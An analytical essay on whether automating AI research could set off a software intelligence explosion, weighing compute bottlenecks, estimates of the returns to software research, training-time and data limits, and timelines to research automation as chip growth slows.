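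Bottlenecks also appear weaker in estimates over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that companies can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but eventually find production methods that suit the new balance of labour and capital. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to make that adjustment in days or weeks instead of years. This assumes they could work out the new methods mostly by thinking. If they had to run experiments to find the best research methods, the adjustment would also require chips.

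Davidson rejects the low ceilings mainly because he finds them implausible. A ceiling of 5.7 times the present pace would apply even to trillions of researchers far more intelligent than any person. He doubts that the limit is below ten times, given everything such researchers could do with today's chips, and he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, compute hardly limits the early stages of automation but can matter a great deal after labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. Few of these claims rest on measurements, so Davidson has weakened the case for a low ceiling without establishing that the ceiling is high.

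### What AI companies' spending shows

Researchers have since estimated the elasticity using data on AI companies. They collected headcounts, wages, training compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more compute per employee a company should buy in response.

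Measuring compute as a number of operations gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. At that elasticity, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute relative to labour halved. Compute and labour would be substitutes, and the CES formula would put no ceiling on output as labour grows.

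The second calculation measured how many near-frontier experiments, comparable in size to its largest training runs, a company could run. The elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and experiments work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

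The results conflict because operations became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought many more operations per employee, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment at, say, 1% of their size cost more than before. Companies paid the higher price rather than replace experiments with cheaper labour, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments.

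The researchers preferred the second calculation and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. However, they had almost no direct data on research compute, so they took the ratio of research to training compute that OpenAI reportedly had in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. This practically assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, and they acknowledged that it could make the second calculation badly wrong.

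The study's other data have problems too, since the headcounts include staff who don't do research and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. The method also assumes that companies divide their money efficiently between researchers and chips. But one reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, even though the company spends far more on chips. By this reader's calculation, the balance of spending was off by a factor of about nine. The study also treats all workers as equally able and equally fast, so it can't show what happens when researchers get better. The study is a good reason to take the objection seriously, but its estimates are too unreliable to use in a forecast.

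### Small and large experiments

Near-frontier experiments may be the wrong measure if researchers can learn enough from small ones. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies discussed this in March 2024 interviews, published in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. That is 900 times as much labour. The researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, and most expected the time that experiments take to be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

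If labour increases 900-fold, software progress becomes 42 times as fast under the Cobb–Douglas formula, 10 times as fast under CES with ρ = −0.2, and about 5 times as fast under CES with ρ = −0.4. The interviewed researchers' range fits CES better. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt didn't mean his formula for such large changes, and half of the imagined increase came from extra copies instead of faster thinking. The researchers were also a small group drawn from the interviewers' professional contacts.

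They expected AI to help most with small experiments. These are usually limited mainly by the time it takes someone to program them, so fast AI programmers could test many more ideas with little compute. Large experiments would speed up less, because teams usually try out the code at small scale first and remove most of the bugs before they commit many chips.

One interviewee thought that avoiding subtler mistakes would bring a significant gain. A researcher may misunderstand a question and realise only after seeing the results that the experiment tested the wrong thing. That wastes compute even if the code has no bugs. AI researchers could also monitor every run and stop unpromising ones early, which would free chips for other experiments.

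The interviewees disagreed about how much researchers could improve their choice of experiments. One said that good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so researchers with more time to plan might pick valuable ones more often. In the shadow evaluations of mid-2026, AI agents continued with poorly designed experiments even after AI reviewers had pointed out the flaws. AI systems would have to get much better at choosing and designing experiments before this saved many chips.

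Small tests can still miss methods that work only at larger scales. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's training. It works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Researchers can reduce this risk by finding the smallest scale at which a test is still informative, but for some methods that scale may be large.

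Other work needs few chips at any scale. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of a company's compute, and one interviewee thought a shortage of skilled people limited it more than a shortage of chips. AI researchers could make many more specialised models this way, or write better instructions and tools for existing ones. Davidson argues more generally in his Forethought note that a company can choose among several routes to better AI and needs only one that isn't short of compute. He says the CES formula leaves this out because it treats research like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

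### Do better algorithms supply more experiments?

Davidson also argues that the CES formula holds the wrong quantity fixed, because compute matters to researchers for the experiments it lets them run. If a compute multiplier halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can test twice as many models of that capability. Software progress would then increase the supply of both experiments and AI labour.

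A sceptic can reply that this holds only while researchers keep testing models of the same capability. If a useful test has to use about 1% of the compute of the largest training run, better algorithms don't let the company run more tests on the same chips, because they make both the test model and the frontier model more capable.

Davidson gives the same answer here as he did on scale-dependent gains. He says progress hasn't slowed even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments each year. A reader pointed out that each company may still be running as many as before. A company that raises its spending on a training run from $1 million to $100 million can raise its experiment budget by the same factor. If it spends half as much on tests as on the run, it can afford 500 tests at a thousandth of the run's size at either scale. Davidson thinks training runs have grown faster than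 companies' own stocks of compute, but he isn't confident.

A chip shortage could ease this bottleneck. Near-frontier experiments came to need more compute because frontier training runs kept growing. If those runs grow more slowly after 2029, the compute needed to test at 1% of their size will also grow more slowly. But gains that depend on larger runs would also come more slowly.

### Greenblatt's criticism of the CES ceiling

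The 5.7-fold ceiling is a multiple of today's pace, so it depends on the assumption that labour and compute are equally limiting today. Greenblatt imagines a company with today's chips but only one researcher, who has ordinary ability and thinks ten times slower than normal. This company could also set its current inputs to 1 and conclude that no amount of talent would make its progress more than 5.7 times as fast. That is absurd, because real companies with the same chips already progress far more than 5.7 times as fast as this one would. The formula treats both inputs alike, so a company with today's researchers and an abacus could also wrongly conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

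The history of the field raises a similar difficulty. Greenblatt estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour has grown by three or four. If the two inputs are balanced now and ρ is −0.4, they must have been extremely unbalanced 13 years ago. If labour was a thousandth of today's level, the formula implies that 10% more of it would have sped up progress by only about 0.1%. Greenblatt doubts that extra researchers would have mattered so little.

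Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against the simple formula and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. He still defended the assumption that both inputs are scarce today, since companies pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more chips. He also thought the argument didn't rule out a version of the formula based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments hasn't changed by many orders of magnitude.

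Greenblatt argues against that version by imagining a company with OpenAI's resources, but whose employees think ten times slower and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expects it to progress perhaps a tenth as fast. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better and faster researchers to run out at exactly the level OpenAI has reached. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against a low ceiling, but not a decisive one, because the slow company might have more chips than its employees could use, whereas real researchers already complain of having too few.

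Greenblatt also suggested a way to keep the ceiling without assuming that compute and labour behave alike. More compute might always speed up progress, while better researchers could multiply that progress only up to some limit, because an experiment can be improved only so much. Nobody has measured that limit. The formulas differ little enough that a forecaster can use either for increases in labour of up to about tenfold, but a forecast for a thousandfold increase depends mainly on the forecaster's view of the ceiling.

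### Did extra compute cause Anthropic's acceleration?

METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share falls below 50% after accounting for growth in research compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but giving researchers more chips for experiments can also speed up their work.

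Tadepalli starts from Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, experiments become the scarce input, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to increase experiment compute K-fold too. If it does, progress rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, AI supplies 55% of the increase and compute 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, so AI gets 44% of the credit and compute 36%, and the remaining 20% has other causes. Tadepalli also cites an Anthropic researcher who told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

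The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last. Chipmakers can't fill their orders, so Anthropic would have had to pay more, wait, or take chips from training and customers. Tadepalli concedes that the assumption is probably false, but finds that the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute for AI's share to return to 80%. The formula's 80% is also only AI's share of what AI and compute contributed together. If a fifth of the acceleration had other causes, AI's share of the whole would be 64%.

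The result is also sensitive to the exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.7, which Greenblatt finds plausible, AI's share would be 56%, and with 0.3 it would be 24%. Tadepalli argues that labour's exponent is probably below 0.55, because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. This argument relies on the same assumption as the elasticity study, that companies divide their spending efficiently, and the assumption may be just as unreliable here.

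Most importantly, Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, without data on how much the company used. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total also covers training and serving customers. Steady fourfold annual growth wouldn't explain an acceleration either, because earlier progress already benefited from compute growing at that rate.

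If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and software supplied two thirds of the old pace, software must now be improving about 2.4 times as fast. Tadepalli's account can explain this without any other cause only if researcher productivity and experiment compute both rose about 2.4-fold above their earlier trends. If experiment compute had been growing fourfold a year along with total compute, it would have had to grow more than ninefold in the year to October 2026, more than doubling its share of Anthropic's chips. That is impossible if experiments already used over about 43% of the chips, and a large shift even if they used much less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute. Regular reports would show whether such a shift took place.

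METR may also have meant something different by AI's share. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. Tadepalli considers this a possible explanation. How METR assigns credit matters because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration excludes acceleration from extra compute, as Cotra notes.

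In a chip shortage, a company can't count on getting the extra chips that its faster researchers could use. In Greenblatt's formula, researchers who are 2.4 times as productive make software progress 2.4 times as fast if their experiment compute also rises to 2.4 times its trend level. If experiment compute stays on trend, they make progress only 1.6 times as fast.

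## Could software progress sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips?

Once AI systems do the research, every improvement in software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to further improvements. But improvements get harder to find. Researchers express the balance between these two effects as a number, r, called the returns to software research. Progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Credible estimates fall on both sides of 1. Even with r below 1, though, the first year after full automation could bring more progress than a recent year did.

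### The feedback condition

Suppose software efficiency grows as cumulative research to the power r. To double efficiency, researchers must then multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. That is about 1.8 times as much if r is 1.2, and 2.7 times if r is 0.7.

When AI systems do the research, doubling efficiency also lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If they get through the work twice as fast, then

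time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case in which the first doubling takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, but improves much less in later years. With r at 1.2 and the same start, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about nine months. That can't happen, so the formula must stop applying before then.

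The formula also exaggerates how quickly progress would speed up or slow down, because twice as many researchers don't make progress twice as fast. They duplicate one another's work, and they need experiments as well as ideas. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that doubling the number of AI researchers would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. With this adjustment, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/r − 1), so each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 1.09 times as long when r is 0.7. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is still r = 1, but at a constant r of 1.2, software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled.

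### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can estimate r from data on human-led research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, measuring effort by the number of researchers, and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought lists Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software, which run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

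Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision figure and adjust it to describe AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips.

| Step | r after this step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | Data on efficiency and researcher numbers |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 | Judgement, guided by small experiments and studies of human productivity |
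| Post-training brings further gains | 4 | Judgement |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers can't exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured rates of progress in image recognition |
| Easy gains run out before full automation | 1.2 | Judgement about how far software can improve |

They then set the range a factor of three either way, from 0.4 to 3.6. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate follows directly from that choice, since 58% of their distribution lies above 1. The estimate summarizes their uncertainty, and the model adds no further evidence for it.

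Most of the steps rest on judgement, and changing one can move the result across the threshold. For example, the second step doubles r because a more capable AI researcher is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. Without that doubling, the median would be about 0.6. As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimate r from gains in running efficiency alone and get 1 to 2, which they consider consistent with 1.2. But this estimate leaves out the last three deductions in the table. Applying them in proportion would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6.

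### Forethought's forecast

Davidson and Houlden's forecast starts from the scenario in the last section's interviews, in which 30 fast AI copies replace each researcher. They estimate that software would then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

Several methods gave Davidson and Houlden figures higher than 8. Those interviews imply about 10 when the researchers estimated the total speed-up directly, and 28 when they estimated each source of it separately. A survey that asked researchers how much they would slow down with less compute implies 21, and a simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden used their judgement to choose 8 as their median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. Some of this speed-up may already have happened. If Anthropic's software is improving about 2.4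 times as fast as before, as the last section estimated, reaching 8 would take a further 3.3-fold increase.

They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within a year, and in about 20% it produced at least ten. A year of progress here means a recent year's gains from compute and software together. They assume each contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

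The initial speed-up matters more to this result than the feedback. With every input at its median, the model produces three years of progress in about ten months, but the pace never rises more than about 16% above its starting level. This is because r soon falls below 1 as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 0.7 and the other inputs stay the same, the pace falls from the beginning, but the first year still brings about 1.7 years' worth of progress.

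The model also assumes that the company gets no new chips, but forecasters expect compute to keep growing, with growth slowing to about 1.7-fold a year. In the model's equations, software keeps improving as long as experiment compute grows, even when r is below 1. With r held at 0.7 and experiment compute growing 1.7-fold a year, software would eventually improve at a little under half its recent pace, or at about 90% of that pace if the company also used its new chips to run more AI researchers. A loop too weak to sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips could therefore still produce substantial progress during a chip shortage, until software neared its limits.

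### The case for lower returns

Data from OpenAI give a lower r than data from computer vision. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated that OpenAI's compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because companies spend about two thirds of their research money on it. With that weighting, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which makes r just under 1.

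But on a fixed stock of chips only the labour grows, and labour has a third of the weight. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, so all of them fall below 1 and the OpenAI figure is about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for the same reason. They argue, as Davidson did in the last section, that growth in compute hasn't let companies run many more near-frontier experiments, so losing that growth would matter less. The dispute over those experiments therefore also explains much of the disagreement about r.

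Anson Ho also argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that some past gains came from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger training runs. Estimates of r therefore count some progress as the result of research when it was due to compute. He thinks this makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, but he still gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

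The fifth step in the table above covers a good part of this problem, which Ho says existing models ignore. That step multiplies r by 9/16 because image recognition improved more slowly when researchers measured it at a fixed level of performance. The earlier calculation for language models at a fixed training budget gives a similar reduction, since efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. This reduction may still be too small. In Patel and Han's experiments at a constant 10¹⁹ FLOP, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, compared with the usual estimate of threefold. Replacing 9/16 with the ratio of these growth rates, measured in logarithms, would lower the median r from 1.2 to about 0.9.

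Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is more pessimistic about the feedback. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even with fully autonomous research. If he means strength in the same sense as r, that puts r at 0.1 to 0.2, below all the estimates above. He still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, and says better data could change his view.

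Much of Naam's evidence concerns how far AI systems are from running the loop at all. In OpenAI's internal records for the first seven months of 2026, models working without human help completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They could finish tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, and that length had not clearly grown by July. By contrast, Mythos Preview completed three-hour tasks at the same success rate on METR's coding tasks. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

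These figures are a good reason to doubt that full automation is very near, although the two sets of tasks differ, as Naam acknowledges. They are little help in estimating r, which describes how much progress additional research brings once AI systems can do it. A system that needs help every 15 minutes could have successors that need none, and the returns to their work could be high or low.

Coordination could also weaken the loop. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as a company adds agents and compute to a problem, more of the work is wasted or duplicated. Trammell (2026) makes this argument more formally in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. At any time, a company's tools let only so many researchers work usefully in parallel. Standard models leave out this limit, so they imply that enough researchers could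 achieve any amount of progress in ten minutes.

In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. If the tools for dividing and combining research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an r above 1 does lead to an explosion. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or never happens, in which case automation only raises the steady rate of growth. Human history is a poor guide to how much these tools limit progress, because a shortage of researchers usually limited it first. AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

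### The case for higher returns

Ho notes that earlier estimates assumed software improved threefold each year, and he now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold. He expects this correction to raise r several-fold. But r is a ratio of growth rates, and on a logarithmic scale, tenfold annual growth is only about 2.1 times as fast as threefold growth. In the OpenAI calculation, r would rise from just under 1 to about 2. After dividing by three for the fixed stock of chips, it would still be only about 0.7.

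Errors in measuring research effort could also make r look too low. OpenAI builds on ideas from universities, where researcher numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting that work would lower the estimated growth rate of research effort, so the same software progress would imply a higher r.

Most models also represent software progress as a way to run more copies of an AI researcher. Better software could instead make each copy smarter, and a thousand mediocre researchers may not replace one who knows which experiment to run. Trammell expects AI systems to improve their research judgement much faster than people can. They could also come to think in more varied ways, though today's copies of a model tend to share the same biases. These gains could raise r a great deal, but researchers don't know how to convert intelligence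 into an equivalent number of workers. An r well above 1 wouldn't be unusual for a technology. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware historically and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, but those figures may be too high, and hardware researchers had growing budgets for physical experiments and factories.

The newest evidence is the acceleration at Anthropic that METR attributed mostly to AI. There are signs of a similar change at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

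This evidence supports a large initial speed-up more than it supports a high r. AI assistance has increased the amount of research as well as its results, and r depends on the ratio between them. A company could double its pace once and then slow down as ideas became harder to find. A pace that kept rising through several doublings of software, while the company's compute stayed the same, would be stronger evidence that r is above 1. No company has been in that position, because compute is still growing fast.

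### Months-long training runs

A better algorithm doesn't produce a better AI researcher until a company has trained a model with it, and pretraining a frontier model can take months. If each generation improves only modestly on the last and still takes months to train, a high r would not produce rapid acceleration.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the generation time as the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, a company can complete only a limited number of cycles in a year, so progress can't become infinitely fast in a finite time, however much each cycle contributes. Still, if every generation took a month and doubled efficiency, software would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year. According to the paper, progress could plausibly speed up until the generation time reached its minimum, continue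 at a steady exponential rate, and then level off.

Companies could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a training run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. They can cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which the length of a training run must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Each doubling of the pace then takes one more doubling of software, for example six instead of five. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed.

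That result assumes that training can keep getting shorter. Trammell notes that many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips can't shorten it indefinitely. Faster chips would help, but a company with a fixed stock can't buy them and would need algorithms that learn in fewer steps. It could also improve the model through short rounds of post-training, or give it better tools and instructions, without repeating pretraining. However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that these quick improvements will soon run out if the underlying model doesn't change. Training time would therefore probably limit the speed of progress but not stop it.

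### New data and real-world feedback

AI systems may also run out of useful training data, especially for skills that a program can't easily grade. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson argues that this problem will be manageable. People learn from far less data than AI systems do, which means much better learning methods must be possible. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. An AI system that learned as efficiently might need only a small amount of human data in each new field.

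Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. AI researchers must design experiments, choose promising ideas, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. They learn these skills through experience and write down only part of what they know. Reed expects that recording experts at work would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would stretch an AI takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for frontier AI developers, told Transformer that there are too few top experts to hire and that rushing the work would "just produce slop". McIntyre has a commercial interest in emphasising how hard these tasks are to build, but he also sees the difficulties directly.

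The data problem is probably milder for AI research than for most other work. An AI company already employs the experts, and its experiments produce new results without a laboratory or a factory. A company improving only its software wouldn't need to record every employee at the chipmaker TSMC, which is one of Reed's examples. But checking that code runs faster is much easier than checking that a research direction was worth pursuing, and the agents' main weakness in the shadow evaluations was poor experimental judgement. If AI systems have to learn that judgement from large experiments, they will learn slowly when chips are scarce.

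The need for data is a stronger objection outside AI research. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough for superintelligence. A company could make its AI researchers vastly more efficient and still lack the data to train AI systems to be good surgeons or factory managers. That would limit what a software intelligence explosion could do elsewhere, but the loop could continue as long as AI systems kept getting better at AI research.

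### How far can learning efficiency improve?

Software must eventually reach a limit, because no algorithm can do expert research on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden begin by estimating how much more efficiently humans learn than the first fully automated AI researchers would. They assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years. If training the AI system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, or four orders of magnitude. Both numbers are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

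Davidson and Houlden think AI training could become more efficient than human learning. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, far too little data for its size by the rules developers use to balance parameters and data. If those rules applied to brains, a better balance would make learning another 4 to 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. AI systems could also study only relevant material, learn from better explanations and share what they learn directly. Davidson and Houlden estimate that these and other improvements would add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of efficiency beyond human learning, for a total gain of 6 to 16.

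This is the most speculative part of their forecast, and they acknowledge that it involves a lot of guesswork. Brains may follow very different rules from language models, and the separate gains may overlap. Gains this large would also far exceed any that researchers have measured. By comparison, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about two orders of magnitude in three years.

In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit, so the distance to the limit affects progress long before software gets there. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance. With 11 orders of magnitude available, the middle of the range, training efficiency could improve about 70-fold before progress began to slow. If human learning were the limit and only four orders of magnitude were available, progress would begin to slow after less than a fivefold improvement.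 The steady decline is an assumption, and returns could instead stay high until software was close to the limit or collapse much earlier.

Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit on AI learning efficiency to lie just above the human level, since people were the first species intelligent enough to do science and need not be close to the best possible. Even if AI systems could only match human learning efficiency, the gain of four orders of magnitude would equal about four years of growth in effective compute at the recent rate of roughly tenfold a year. That would be enough to fit three years of progress into one year, but not ten.

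## Will research automation arrive before chip growth slows?

The feedback loop described in the last section starts only once AI systems can do most of the research. The largest training runs should keep growing quickly until 2029. With software improving threefold a year, AI systems will take over most research by then if the first system able to do so needs less than about 1,700 times the effective compute of 2026's largest model. With software improving tenfold a year, the limit is about 60,000 times. Nobody has measured how much effective compute such a system needs, and forecasters predict different dates mainly because they guess different amounts.

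### How long would the gap take to close?

The gap is the factor by which effective compute still has to grow before a model can do most AI research. If training compute and software efficiency both grow at steady rates,

years = log(gap) ÷ log(hardware growth × software growth)

Hardware growth here means the factor by which the training compute of the largest runs rises each year. Suppose the gap is 1,000-fold. If hardware growth is 3.9-fold, as Nesov projects for 2026 to 2028, and software improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 11.7-fold a year and the gap closes in about 2.8 years.

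The table repeats the calculation for slower hardware growth. Nesov projects average growth of 2.2-fold for 2028 to 2031, and expects 1.4-fold if budgets stop rising and only the chips improve. For software, threefold is the low end of the frontier estimates, and tenfold is Anson Ho's guess, which is close to the lowest rate that Ajeya Cotra infers for Anthropic today.

Software progress might also slow when hardware growth does. If hardware growth fell from 3.9-fold to 2.2-fold, it would be 58% as fast on a logarithmic scale. A proportional slowdown in software would reduce threefold progress to 1.9-fold.

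| Hardware growth per year | Software 3×, unaffected | Software 3×, slowing in proportion | Software 10×, unaffected | Software 10×, slowing in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9× | 2.8 years | 2.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 2.2× | 3.7 years | 4.8 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.4× | 4.8 years | 11.4 years | 2.6 years | 7.6 years |

About half of software progress seems to depend on growing compute, so the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. If exactly half does, threefold software progress closes the gap in 4.2 years if hardware grows 2.2-fold and in 6.8 years if it grows 1.4-fold.

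Hardware growth will change along the way, so it is more useful to estimate how large a gap could close before the slowdown. In Nesov's projection, the compute used in the largest training run grows about 60-fold between the 2026 and 2029 models. If software progress is threefold a year, it multiplies that growth by 27 over three years, for a total of about 1,700-fold. If it is tenfold a year, it multiplies the hardware growth by 1,000 instead.

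If the gap is a million-fold and software improves threefold a year, much of the gap will remain in 2029. With hardware then growing 1.7-fold a year, the gap closes around 2033 if software keeps improving at the same rate, and around 2036 if software slows in proportion to hardware. Without any slowdown, the gap would close in late 2031, so the slowdown delays this by between one and a half and four and a half years.

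### Guessing the size of the gap

The 1,000-fold gap is only an example. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, has tried to estimate the distance to a nearer milestone called the automated coder. It defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group's model originally used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. Forecasters had to decide what horizon an automated coder would need, and they had little evidence to guide them. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). His median estimate at the time was that the horizon doubles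 every four months, so that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

By August the group preferred a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

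The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April survey, while a METR trial found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. If the other inputs stay the same, the automated coder would arrive in September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and in spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04.

An automated coder still couldn't do mostly autonomous research. Anthropic compares the missing ability to that of its most senior staff, who decide which problems are worth working on. If that judgement doesn't improve steadily with effective compute, no single number can describe the gap, so the formula can't give a date.

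### A model of the slowdown

The columns in which software slows in proportion follow the same rule as the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). In that model, growth in compute causes growth in METR's time horizon at 50% reliability. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute that companies used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

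In their model, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic multiplier A. Researchers raise A by running experiments, and ideas get harder to find as A rises. After an adjustment period, which the researchers expect to be short,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of experiment compute

λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β corresponds to r in the last section, but with experiment compute as the only research input. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, both parts of effective compute grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

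This conclusion depends on leaving out labour. If only experiments limit research, no number of automated researchers can speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, and that their model holds only until one begins. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, so this result is a poor guide to a company whose AI systems multiply its research labour many times over.

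The model also assumes that each 1% increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. To test this, they compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in one family share nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% when they also corrected for models trained on an inefficient balance of parameters and data. With their slope of about 0.45, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

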